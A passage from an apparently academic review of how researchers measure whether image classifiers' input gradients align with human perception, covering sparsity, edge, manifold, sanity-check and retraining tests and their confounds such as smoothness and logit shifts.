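averaged over many pairs. Only the part of the similarity that depends on the particular photograph survives the subtraction. Reversing the sign of the gradient is another cheap check. If $-g$ scored about as well as $g$, LPIPS would be comparing outlines and not the direction in which the image should change.

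An edge map of the photograph, made without a classifier, could also have high LPIPS similarity to the score. Given a clean photograph, the denoiser removes fine detail that it cannot distinguish from noise, so the score contains much of that detail with its sign reversed. A gradient map that only traces the photograph's outlines would share this structure without containing any information about classes.

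It would also help to know what LPIPS similarity a nearly optimal classifier would get. The class score minus the score of the data, both available from the denoisers, approximates the optimal gradient, so its LPIPS similarity to the reference would provide an estimate. If robust networks exceeded this estimate, a higher similarity could not mean that a network was closer to optimal.

All of these controls still use LPIPS, and testing whether LPIPS suits gradient maps requires human judgments. The procedure that produced BAPPS would work with little change. Participants would see a score map and two classifiers' gradient maps for the same photograph, and choose the gradient map more similar to the score map. A few thousand such choices, collected at several contrast settings, would show how often LPIPS and its robust variants agree with people on these images.

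## Measures taken from the gradient alone, and tests of what the classifier uses

Researchers can also evaluate a gradient without a reference direction or human raters. They can measure how few pixels it concentrates on, how closely it follows the edges in the photograph, or how much of it lies along the data manifold. These measures are easy to compute, but a gradient can score well on each of them for reasons that have little to do with perception. They also don't establish whether a gradient that looks right shows what the classifier relies on.

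### Sparsity depends on the kind of attack

A gradient is sparse if a few of its values are large and the rest are close to zero. Hoyer sparsity measures this for a gradient $g$ with $d$ values:

$$H(g) = \frac{\sqrt d - \|g\|_1/\|g\|_2}{\sqrt d - 1},$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\|g\|_2$ is the length. With four values, $(5,0,0,0)$ scores 1, $(4,3,0,0)$ scores 0.6 and $(1,1,1,1)$ scores 0. Multiplying the gradient by a constant changes nothing. A simpler measure, the share of values below a fixed threshold, lacks this property. Adversarial training shrinks gradients, so that share would rise even if the pattern stayed the same.

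Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, trace sparsity to the norm that limits the attack. Suppose an attack may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$, which is called a max-norm attack. For small changes $\delta$ the output moves by about $\langle g,\delta\rangle$, and the worst $\delta$ shifts every value by $\epsilon$ according to the sign of the gradient:

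$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \langle g,\delta\rangle = \epsilon\,\|g\|_1 .$$

If the attack limits the length of the change instead, the worst case is $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. Adversarial training thus works roughly like a penalty on one of these two norms of the gradient, and penalties on the sum of absolute values are known to produce sparse solutions.

A two-pixel example shows why. Suppose two classes differ by 2 in the first pixel and by 1 in the second, and a linear classifier's output must differ by 1 between them. The weights $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0.4, 0.2)$ both satisfy this. The first pair has the smaller sum (0.5 against 0.6), while the second has the smaller length (0.45 against 0.50). Max-norm training would favor the first pair, which gives no weight to the second pixel even though that pixel is informative.

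The theorem of Lunk and colleagues covers networks with one hidden layer and two classes. It applies to a training method similar to adversarial training, and the two are identical only for certain losses. As the data and the network grow, and the attack budget and weight decay shrink at matching rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that is as accurate as possible. If several classifiers are equally accurate, training selects one for which a combination of average $\|g\|_1$ and a measure of complexity is small. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, so the evidence for those is experimental.

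In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a published ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Hoyer sparsity rose with the budget of max-norm training. In two-layer networks that classified frogs and ships, sparsity was about 0.12 after standard training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 after training with the theorem's own objective. For comparison, independent normal noise has $\|g\|_1/\|g\|_2 \approx 0.80\sqrt d$, which gives a Hoyer sparsity of 0.21 for a CIFAR-10 image. By this measure, the adversarially trained network's gradient was about as sparse as noise, and it was sparser than the standard network's only because the standard network's gradient values were unusually even in size.

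The most useful result for interpreting sparsity is an ablation in which Lunk and colleagues trained the ResNet-18 against attacks of limited length. The network became more robust, but its Hoyer sparsity hardly changed, and fell slightly at larger attack budgets. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that networks trained this way were much better at guiding changes that people recognise than networks trained against max-norm attacks. If sparsity measured perceptual alignment, the max-norm networks should have done better.

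### Gradients that follow edges

*Tsipras and colleagues* had noticed edges in robust gradients by eye, and *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* measures how closely gradients match a photograph's edges. Its edge map sums the squared horizontal and vertical rates of change at each pixel. The score is the correlation, over all pixels of a photograph, between the logarithm of this map and the logarithm of the gradient map. The table gives averages over 10,000 ImageNet photographs for one type of network, a Swin Transformer.

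| Training | Accuracy under attack | Edge correlation, logit gradient | Edge correlation, loss gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0% | −0.45 | −0.44 |
| Penalty on the gradient | 51.6% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial | 56.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Trained to match edges | 35.0% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The sign changes because the standard network's gradient is largest in flat regions such as sky, while the robust networks' gradients are largest at edges. The second row also supports the account of max-norm training above, because that network saw no adversarial examples. Penalising $\|g\|_1$ for the loss gradient on ordinary photographs was enough to produce most of the robustness.

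The score is much less informative among the robust networks. Two of them have the same correlation, although one withstands attacks noticeably better. The network trained to match edges ranks first of the three with the logit gradient and last with the loss gradient, and it is the least robust. An edge map would get a perfect score, even though it needs no classifier. The edges include those of fences, clouds and other objects unrelated to the class, so in a photo of a dog, a gradient that traced only the dog would score lower than one that traced everything.

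### The share that lies along the data manifold

The tangent share comes closer to a theory of why some gradients look meaningful. If $P_x$ projects a vector onto the tangent space of the data manifold at the photograph $x$, then

$$T(x) = \frac{\|P_x\, g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2} .$$

The share is 1 when a small step along the gradient stays on the manifold and 0 when the step leads straight off it.

The tangent space has to be estimated. For CIFAR-10, Srinivas and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and then reconstructs it. Changing each number slightly shifts the reconstruction in one direction, and the 128 directions together span the estimated tangent space. The expected share of a random direction's squared length that lies in this space is $128/3{,}072$, or about 0.04.

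Their theorem links this share to robustness. Add small random noise $u$ to the photograph, with equal variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The output changes by about $\langle g,u\rangle$, whose average square is $\sigma^2\|g\|_2^2$. Now remove the part of the noise that lies in the tangent space and call the rest $u_{\text{off}}$. The average square falls to $\sigma^2\|g - P_x g\|_2^2$, so as the noise shrinks,

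$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x)]^2}{\mathbb{E}\,[f(x+u)-f(x)]^2} \;\longrightarrow\; 1 - T(x).$$

With a tangent share of 0.30, off-manifold noise produces 70% of the squared change in output, compared with 96% for a random gradient. Having a high tangent share is therefore the same as being relatively insensitive to small off-manifold noise. This holds for any differentiable function, so it doesn't explain why robust training should raise the share.

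Srinivas and colleagues argue informally that penalizing the gradient's length mainly shrinks the part that leads off the manifold. The penalty acts on the part along the manifold too, but the classifier needs that part to tell the classes apart, because the photographs differ along the manifold. Training can shrink the off-manifold part without losing accuracy. Their measurements are consistent with this argument. As they strengthened the robust training of CIFAR-10 networks, the response to off-manifold noise fell steadily, while the response to noise along the manifold stayed about the same until the strongest settings, where it fell along with accuracy.

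Their standard networks responded more strongly to off-manifold noise than to noise of the same size along the manifold. For small noise, this would put the tangent share below the chance level of 0.04. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, found instead that standard gradients were above chance on all six datasets they tried. A likely reason for the difference is that they trained their classifiers on images that an autoencoder had generated or reconstructed, which lie on the estimated manifold, while real photographs lie only near it. They also used the unsquared ratio $\|P_x g\|_2/\|g\|_2$, for which chance is $\sqrt{k/d}$ with a $k$-dimensional tangent space, but this does not explain the difference because squaring does not move a value from one side of chance to the other.

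Both teams found that robust training helps, and Bordt and colleagues found that it raised the tangent ratio on every dataset. Bordt and colleagues also asked people to compare images without telling them what the images were. People judged the tangent part of a digit's gradient map to be more structured than the remainder. On CIFAR-10, people thought that the gradient multiplied by the input image highlighted the object better than the plain gradient did, and the product also had the higher tangent ratio. The CIFAR-10 comparison is weak evidence, because multiplying by the input image puts that image into the map.

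A gradient can also look structured without having anything to do with the classifier's decision. Bordt and colleagues point out that anything projected onto the tangent space looks structured, including random noise. A gradient that changed only the cushion under the cat could have a tangent share of 1, and so could the same gradient with its sign reversed.

The ratio also depends on the autoencoder and the image size. An autoencoder with too few dimensions tends to give blurry reconstructions, and its tangent space then favours smooth gradients. One with nearly as many dimensions as the image has pixel values would give a ratio close to 1 for every vector. When Bordt and colleagues enlarged digits from 32 to 256 pixels across, which doesn't change the manifold's structure, the ratio fell for every method.

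Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, had measured something similar over larger steps. They attacked images, passed them through a generative autoencoder, and used the distance between each attacked image and its reconstruction to estimate how far the image lay from the data manifold. On digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, attacked images ended closer to the estimated manifold when the network had been adversarially trained, and stronger training brought them closer still. They suggest that a standard network's decision boundary tilts towards directions in which the data barely vary, so the shortest path across the boundary leads off the manifold. Using two classes of points in the plane, they showed that adversarial training removes this tilt.

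### Changing the gradient without changing the answers

Every measure so far assumes that the gradient says something about the classifier. For logit gradients, this can fail completely because of the ambiguity that Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out. A function $h(x)$ added to every logit cancels out of the probabilities but not out of the logit gradients:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i+h}}{\sum_j e^{f_j+h}} = \frac{e^{h}\,e^{f_i}}{e^{h}\sum_j e^{f_j}} = p_i , \qquad\text{while}\qquad \nabla \tilde f_i = \nabla f_i + \nabla h .$$

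The new classifier is therefore exactly as robust as the old one, whatever $h$ does to its logit gradients.

This makes it easy to cheat on most of the measures. With $h(x) = c\,x_1$ and a large $c$, every logit gradient is concentrated almost entirely in one pixel value, so its Hoyer sparsity is close to 1. With $h(x) = \tfrac c2\|x\|_2^2$, the added gradient is $c\,x$, a multiple of the photograph. If the original gradient was perpendicular to the photograph and had the same norm, $c = 10$ raises the cosine with the input from 0 to 0.995. Adding a large multiple of the log density of images would similarly raise the similarity to the score of the data. A classifier that any small perturbation can fool could therefore have excellent alignment scores.

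In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, the altered network's heatmaps highlighted the upper left corner of the image, largely regardless of the class. That alteration was deliberate, but a loss that depends only on the probabilities doesn't favor one $h$ over another during training, so two networks could differ in their logit scores because of an $h$ that doesn't affect their decisions.

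Using the gradient of the log probability removes $h$ and is the better default, but it doesn't solve every problem. Srinivas and Fleuret add a tiny, rapid wave to the loss, such as $0.001 \sin(10{,}000\,x_1)$. The loss changes by at most 0.001, but its derivative with respect to $x_1$ can change by 10. SmoothGrad would average out a wave like this. More commonly, the loss gradient is nearly zero where the classifier is confident. Small irregularities left over from training can then dominate the gradient's direction, and the cosine and the tangent share depend only on direction.

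### Networks with random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed two tests that any saliency map of a classifier should pass. In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A map fails if it stays the same, because it then cannot be explaining anything the network learned.

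Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests, so they passed. Guided Backprop produces much sharper maps by discarding negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps were nearly the same when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector.

The gradient multiplied by the input image gave mixed results. In the map for a photograph of a bird, the bird was still visible after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed fairly high when they used absolute values, but dropped to zero almost at once when they kept the signs. Someone looking at the map, or using a measure that ignores signs, could have mistaken an untrained network for a trained one.

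Passing the first test shows that a saliency map changes when the weights are randomised, but not that the original map marked the right pixels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) notes that the outcome depends on how the weights are randomised, and suggests that random weights make the network less smooth and its gradients noisier. That noise alone could change the map. The test would be more useful applied to the alignment measures themselves, because a score that is as high for a random network as for a trained one is measuring the architecture or the photograph.

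### Removing pixels and retraining

If a gradient map marks the pixels that matter, removing those pixels should lower the classifier's accuracy more than removing others. One can blank them out and run the same classifier again, but the altered images are unlike anything in its training data, and the classifier may fail for that reason alone. Remove-and-retrain tests therefore blank out the marked pixels in all the training and test images and train a new network on the altered training images.

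Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, keep the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in one copy of the dataset and the $k$% with the smallest in another. They train a new network on each copy and subtract the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

If the new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top fifth of the pixels and 75% with the bottom fifth, the result is −5 points. A random ranking gives zero on average, so the map's ranking is worse than chance.

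For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, the difference was negative whenever Shah and colleagues kept fewer than 40% of the pixels, meaning that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative. Adversarially trained ResNets had clearly positive differences, which grew with the training budget. Small, standard fully connected networks also had positive differences on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothing they were mostly no better than random.

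Kim and colleagues ran two tests on CIFAR-10, removing the most important pixels in one and the least important in the other. Scores mostly rose with the strength of adversarial training and fell as accuracy rose. The exception was the plain gradient of networks trained against attacks of limited length, in the test that removes unimportant pixels. These networks were better at identifying important pixels, while networks trained against max-norm attacks were better at identifying unimportant ones. This fits the look of their gradients, which Kim and colleagues describe as smooth for the first group and sparse but discontinuous for the second.

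These experiments show that the pixels a robust gradient ranks highly carry more information about the class, but not that the original classifier used that information, because the accuracy is that of a different network, which may have learned different cues. Redundant features can also make a faithful map score poorly. If a cat's two ears are equally informative and the classifier uses only the left one, a faithful map marks the left ear, yet removing it barely lowers the new network's accuracy. The shape of the removed region can also reveal the class, as when cutting out a cat along its outline leaves a cat-shaped hole.

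The results on edges suggest another explanation for the gap between standard and robust networks. Standard gradients are largest in flat regions, and robust gradients are largest at edges. A network trained only on the edges in images will probably recognise more than one trained only on flat regions such as sky, whatever the original classifier relied on. These studies compared gradients with random rankings and, in the work of Shah and colleagues, with the fixed ranking of a linear classifier. An edge detector would have been a more demanding baseline. If it matched the robust gradients, DiffROAR would provide little evidence about what the classifier uses.

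An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret illustrates this worry. They ranked the pixels in CIFAR-100 images by importance, using either a standard network's own gradients or those of other networks. They then removed the least important pixels and measured how well the standard network kept its accuracy without retraining. Gradients from a network trained with a gradient penalty, and from one whose logits were trained to behave like log densities, identified the standard network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. Much of their success must therefore come from information about the images rather than about the standard network.

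They also warn against measuring the effect of removal by the change in a logit, because this measure can be manipulated in the same way as the gradient. Adding $h$ to all logits changes the measured effect of turning $x$ into $x'$ by $h(x') - h(x)$, but leaves accuracy and probabilities unchanged.

### Images where the relevant part is known

Artificial images avoid the need for a second network, because the experimenter decides which part is informative. In the BlockMNIST images of Shah and colleagues, one half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other shows a square with lines across it, which is the same for both classes. The digit appears at the top or bottom at random. Standard and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their predictions.

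The robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit, while the standard networks' gradients highlighted both the digit and the square. When Shah and colleagues always put the digit at the top, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. This suggests that they had been highlighting places where the digit appears in other images, an effect Shah and colleagues call feature leakage. They also proved that leakage can be total for a very wide network with one hidden layer on a simplified dataset. In that setting, one optimal classifier of the kind that training approaches has a gradient that is equally large at every position where the signal could be and zero everywhere else.

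A version with five numbers shows how this happens and how robustness can prevent it. One number, at a random position, is $+1$ or $-1$ and gives the class. The rest are 0. The sum $f(x) = x_1 + \dots + x_5$ classifies every input correctly, and its gradient is $(1,1,1,1,1)$ everywhere. But if an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35, the sum at $(1,0,0,0,0)$ can fall to $1 - 5 \times 0.35 = -0.75$, which makes the classifier wrong.

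A more robust classifier first moves each number 0.35 towards zero, or all the way to zero if it is closer than that, and then adds up the results. In the worst case, the signal contributes $0.65 - 0.35 = 0.30$ and the other four numbers contribute nothing, so the answer stays correct. At $(1,0,0,0,0)$, this classifier's gradient is $(1,0,0,0,0)$, which is nonzero only at the signal. Shah and colleagues found both patterns in trained networks in a similar experiment, with five possible signal positions and five that never held a signal.

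The leaky gradient describes the function correctly. Raising the second number would raise the sum, just as drawing a digit over the square would presumably affect a BlockMNIST network. A gradient describes how the output would respond to small changes, but people tend to read it as a record of which parts of the input produced the answer. For the robust classifier in this example, the parts that the output is sensitive to happen to be the parts that produced the answer.

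Srinivas and colleagues tested which parts of an image a classifier relies on without ranking pixels. Their images each contained a digit and an unrelated letter "A". They added noise to only the digit or only the letter and compared how much the output changed. A standard ResNet-18 was less sensitive to noise on the letter than on the digit, and this difference was relatively much larger in an adversarially trained ResNet-18. That network's gradients also looked aligned with human perception, so in this test the gradients' appearance was consistent with the classifier's behaviour.

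In both datasets, however, the part that a person would call relevant is also the only part that helps with classification. A classifier that relies on something people consider irrelevant is a harder case. One could create this case from the same images by putting an "A" beside every even digit and a "B" beside every odd one, then training a robust network to tell even from odd. If the network used the letter, a faithful gradient would highlight it, and someone looking for the digit would call the gradient misaligned.

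## Whether the measures agree and what they measure

Nobody can observe perceptual alignment directly, so there is no true value to check a measure against. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as anxiety, and in 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to validate measures without one. Measures of the same construct should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree much less with measures of other constructs (discriminant validity). If a new anxiety questionnaire agrees with the established ones but agrees just as well with a test of reading speed, the agreement between the questionnaires is weak evidence that they measure anxiety, because they may all be measuring how fast people read.

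Campbell and Fiske also warned that two scores can agree because they come from the same kind of test, so they recommended measuring several constructs, each with several methods. Two measures of gradients might agree because both discard the gradient's sign, or because both rely on features from the same network.

Noise has the opposite effect and hides real agreement. If $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of two measures, for example the correlation of each measure's scores on two separate sets of photographs, then

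$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}.$$

Two measures of exactly the same property would correlate at 0.85 if their reliabilities were 0.9 and 0.8, and at only 0.5 if both reliabilities were 0.5. A low correlation is therefore hard to interpret without the reliabilities, which tend to be lower when the classifiers being compared are similar.

### Few classifiers have more than one kind of score

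Testing whether the measures agree requires scoring the same classifiers with different measures. The table lists such comparisons, and a dash marks a pair of measures with no known comparison.

| Measures | Compared by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the nearest point of the other class; cosine with the input | Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues | Same order for three training methods |
| Inception Score; FID | Yin and colleagues | Both improve with dual training, but they rank some networks differently |
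| Inception Score and FID; distance from the score of the data | Zhu and colleagues | Same order for two robust networks |
| ClickMe maps; timed recognition | Fel and colleagues | Both tend to worsen as accuracy rises, and harmonized networks do better on both |
| ClickMe maps; five other comparisons with people | Chang Ortega and colleagues | Different best settings |
| LPIPS similarity to the score; response to off-manifold noise | Srinivas and colleagues | Agree up to moderate robustness, then diverge |
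| Distance of attacked images from the data manifold; remove-and-retrain tests | Kim and colleagues | Both mostly improve with stronger adversarial training |
| ClickMe maps; cosine, LPIPS or tangent share | – | |
| People naming altered photographs; cosine, LPIPS or tangent share | – | |
| People rating gradient maps; cosine, LPIPS or tangent share | – | |
| Cosine; LPIPS | – | |
| FID; LPIPS or tangent share | – | |

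Most of the missing comparisons are between measures that involve people and measures computed from the gradient alone. For example, nobody knows whether a network with a cosine of 0.04 changes photographs more recognisably than one with 0.02. Some of these comparisons would take little work, since robust ResNet-50 networks with training budgets of 1 and 3 are publicly available.

There is more evidence on whether measures of human-like vision in general agree. *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?* (Ahlert, Klein and colleagues, 2024) collects scores that compare networks with human behaviour or with primate brain recordings. For 80 networks with scores on 69 measures, the average correlation between measures was 0.20. The ClickMe score, available for 42 networks, did not correlate significantly with any other measure.

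The ClickMe result is weaker than it sounds, partly because Ahlert and colleagues corrected strictly for the number of comparisons. A correlation across the 42 networks had to reach about 0.5 to count as significant. In addition, 13 of the networks were variants of one small network. Behavioural measures did correlate strongly with each other, especially when they used the same images, but this agreement may come from their shared method, a problem Campbell and Fiske warned about.

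### From classifying images to modelling them

Chang Ortega and colleagues compared measures under more controlled conditions, using joint energy-based models. They kept the architecture, a Wide ResNet, and varied only the balance between two training goals. The discriminative goal $L_D$ is the average of $\log p(y \mid x)$, which rewards correct classification. The generative goal $L_G$ is the average of $\log p(x)$, which rewards a good model of the images themselves. Training maximises

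$$\alpha\,\frac{\|\nabla_\theta L_D\|}{\|\nabla_\theta L_G\|}\,L_G + (1-\alpha)\,L_D ,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. The ratio keeps either goal from swamping the other. The mixing weight $\alpha$ ran from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative) in steps of 0.1, giving 11 networks for each training set.

| What the benchmark compares with people | Best mixing weight |
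|---|---|
| Which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original (BAPPS) | 0.6 |
| How glossy a computer-generated surface looks | 0.5 |
| How answers spread over ten classes when people disagree (CIFAR-10H) | 0.8 |
| Which distorted photographs are hard to classify | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Whether shape or texture decides the class when they conflict | About 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Which parts of a photograph matter (ClickMe) | 0.3 |

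Chang Ortega and colleagues conclude that human alignment always peaks between the two extreme weights. But if the best of the 11 weights were random on each benchmark, it would still fall between the extremes on all six benchmarks 30% of the time. The gradual change in scores around the middle is better evidence, though most of the curves average only two training runs.

The purely generative extreme also had no realistic chance of doing well on benchmarks that use the network's class answers. Training on $\log p(x)$ uses no labels, so the network never learns which output stands for "cat". Chang Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that this network's classification layer was untrained, and they left the network out of one analysis of shape bias for that reason. Its failure on these benchmarks is not evidence about its internal features. The gloss and BAPPS benchmarks are fairer because they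 use features instead of class answers, and an intermediate weight did best on those too.

Shape bias fits the general claim least well. Each test image combines the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's texture. Shape bias is the share of decisions that follow the outline, among those that follow either cue. People score about 0.96. According to Chang Ortega and colleagues, shape bias rose steadily with the mixing weight, reaching almost 0.7 in the best mixed networks. By shape bias alone, the best weight would be the highest one with a usable classification layer. The reported optimum of 0.5 to 0.6 is instead based on the distance to the human result on a plot that also includes accuracy. A peak in the middle therefore seems to depend on counting accuracy as part of alignment.

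Only the ClickMe benchmark concerns attribution maps, and its maps are not ordinary input gradients. The ImageNet networks do not see pixels. A pretrained autoencoder first compresses each photograph to a code $z$, and the network works on that code. To get a map in pixels, Chang Ortega and colleagues took the gradient of the network's energy with respect to the code and multiplied it by the derivative of the decoder, $J$. Up to sign, this is

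$$m = J(z)\,\nabla_z \log p(z).$$

The result shows how the decoded picture would change if the code became slightly more probable, whereas an ordinary input gradient would pass back through the encoder. Maps made this way contain only changes that the decoder can produce, so they lie along the decoder's estimate of the data manifold and would look structured whatever the network had learned. All 11 networks share the decoder, so it can't explain the differences between them, but it makes their scores hard to compare with those of other classifiers.

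Using the energy is also a problem at $\alpha = 0$, because purely discriminative training leaves it largely undetermined. The energy, like the logits, can change without affecting any class probability. The maps at $\alpha = 0$ may therefore be fragmented because the energy is untrained, while at 0.3 it has had some training. Repeating the benchmark with the gradient of $\log p(y \mid x)$ would test whether the peak reflects what the classifier uses.

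The benchmarks also disagree less about any one set of networks than the range from 0.3 to 0.8 suggests, because the network whose best weight is 0.8 was trained on CIFAR-10 and the one whose best weight is 0.3 was trained on ImageNet. Among the ImageNet networks alone, the best weights run from 0.3 to about 0.6. That spread is still some evidence that the benchmarks don't all measure a single property, since a single property should peak at one weight, apart from noise.

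### Two groups can produce a correlation by themselves

Many papers validate a measure by showing that robust classifiers score higher than standard ones. If two measures both do this, they will correlate across a mixed collection of classifiers even if they contradict each other everywhere else. An invented example shows how:

| Model | Training | Rank on measure A | Rank on measure B |
|---|---|---|---|
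| 1 | Robust | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | Robust | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Robust | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Standard | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | Standard | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | Standard | 6 | 4 |

The squared rank differences add up to 16, so Spearman's correlation is $1 - 96/210 = 0.54$. But within each group it is −1, so someone choosing between two robust classifiers would pick a different one depending on which measure they used.

Testing more models does not help. With $n$ models in each group and the order reversed within both, the correlation is

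$$\rho = 1 - \frac{2(n^2-1)}{4n^2-1},$$

which approaches 0.5 as $n$ grows. With 100 models per group, it would be highly significant, and the measures would still disagree about every pair of models from the same group.

Any quantity that differs between adversarially trained and standard classifiers would pass the same test. Training time, for example, would correlate with most alignment scores, because adversarial training takes longer. The agreement across training methods between the two cosines of Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues partly reflects this difference between the groups. Comparing robust classifiers with each other is a more demanding test, and the results are less clear. In Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo's experiment, raising the perturbation budget used in training from 3 to 10 did not make the image changes more recognisable to people.

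### Smoothness as a rival explanation

Robust classifiers have smoother gradients, so a measure of alignment could actually be measuring smoothness. A similar confusion has occurred in research on human-like behaviour. Researchers used Imagen, a large image generator, as a classifier, and its mistakes were more like people's than those of any earlier network. Some saw this as evidence that human vision is generative. But Imagen shrinks its input to 64 pixels across, which removes fine detail. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) removed fine detail from the test images of an ordinary classifier, a CLIP model, without retraining it.

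| | Error consistency | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| CLIP model | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP model, images shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.35 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| CLIP model, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Error consistency measures how much two observers agree about which images are hard, corrected for chance. If they are both right or both wrong on a share $o$ of the images, and chance would give $e$, their error consistency is $(o-e)/(1-e)$. Blurring moved the CLIP model past Imagen and closed more than half of CLIP's gap to people. Wolff and colleagues also trained a filter to maximise error consistency. Like blurring, the filter removed fine detail, and it reached an error consistency of 0.38.

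Their explanation is that people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, too briefly for the eye and early visual system to pass on much fine detail. Blurring therefore gives the classifier roughly the input that the visual cortex receives. If this is right, smoothness is more than a nuisance in such comparisons, because ignoring fine detail is part of how people see.

As the blur increased, shape bias kept rising, while error consistency rose to a peak and then fell. Chang Ortega and colleagues found the same trends as they increased the mixing weight. They held the architecture fixed, but generative training may still have made the network rely on coarser patterns. Blurring the images given to their purely discriminative network would test this.

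The peak in error consistency is also partly a result of arithmetic. If a person is right on 72% of the images and a classifier on 90%, they can agree on at most 82%, and they would be expected to agree on 67.6% by chance, so error consistency cannot exceed 0.44. If their accuracies are equal, the limit is 1. Anything that moves a classifier's accuracy through the human level therefore tends to produce a peak. The peak that Srinivas and colleagues found with LPIPS could similarly come from the gradient's smoothness.

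Wolff and colleagues measured behaviour and not gradients, but blurring the input has a direct effect on the gradient. Write the blur as a matrix $B$ and the new classifier as $f_B(x) = f(Bx)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f_B(x) = B^\top\, \nabla f(Bx),$$

and for a symmetric blur $B^\top = B$, so the new gradient is itself blurred. Take a linear classifier with weights $(5,-3,5,-3)$ and a blur that averages neighbouring pairs of pixels. The gradient of the new classifier is $(1,1,1,1)$, without any speckle. A blurred standard classifier would thus be a useful control for every measure of gradients. It has smooth gradients, but an attacker can still use broad patterns that survive the blur, so it need not be robust.

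Researchers can also correct for smoothness statistically. If measures A and B correlate at $r_{AB}$, and each correlates with smoothness $S$, the correlation that remains after removing a linear effect of smoothness is

$$r_{AB\cdot S} = \frac{r_{AB} - r_{AS}\,r_{BS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AS}^2)(1-r_{BS}^2)}} .$$

With hypothetical correlations of 0.6 between the measures and 0.8 between each measure and smoothness, this gives $(0.6 - 0.64)/0.36 = -0.11$, so smoothness would account for all of the agreement. But if people can only make sense of a gradient when it is fairly smooth, the correction also removes part of what the measures are meant to capture.

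### Aligned-looking gradients without matching robustness

Measures of alignment may also be capturing robustness. Researchers have treated aligned gradients as a sign of robustness, and Kaur and colleagues suggested that such gradients may be a general property of robust classifiers. If alignment and robustness always occurred together, a measure of alignment would add nothing to a measure of robustness.

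One defence against attacks has separated gradient alignment from robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a classifier that takes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions and combines the predictions from several internal layers. Starting from a blank image and following the gradient towards "cat" produced cat-like features, and the classifier also seemed very robust in standard tests. The aligned gradients counted as further support for the claim that it was robust.

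In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) then tested the classifier with attacks adapted to its design. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The standard tests had overestimated its robustness because its randomness and its way of combining layers obscured the directions an attack needs. For comparison, an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 37.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Ganz and colleagues, which used the same limit on the change to each pixel value but a different set of attacks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that aligned gradients are not a trustworthy signal of robustness, and mention an earlier defence that also had interpretable gradients but modest robustness.

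They judged the gradients by eye, and only some of the perturbations their own attack found were easy to interpret. The case is therefore good evidence that gradients can look aligned without much robustness, but it doesn't show how the classifier would score on a numerical measure. It also does little to rule out smoothness as the explanation, because using several resolutions strengthens broad patterns relative to speckle, as in the pictures Fort and Whitaker made with CLIP models.

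Conversely, a network can be robust without being aligned, as was the most accurate network that Linsley and colleagues attacked. Across their 283 networks, vision transformers withstood larger changes than convolutional networks, but attacks on the convolutional networks matched the human maps better. So the amount of change a network withstands is at least partly separate from where the change falls.

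A test that does not use class gradients at photographs supports the same conclusion. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and changed it until one layer of a network responded almost as it did to a chosen photograph. People then sorted the resulting images, called metamers, into 16 categories. For standard networks, people found metamers from late layers almost unrecognisable, although the networks classified them correctly. Some changes to training made the metamers more recognisable without making the network more robust. How well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did, which suggests that each network is peculiar in which differences between images it ignores.

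### When a measure becomes a training target

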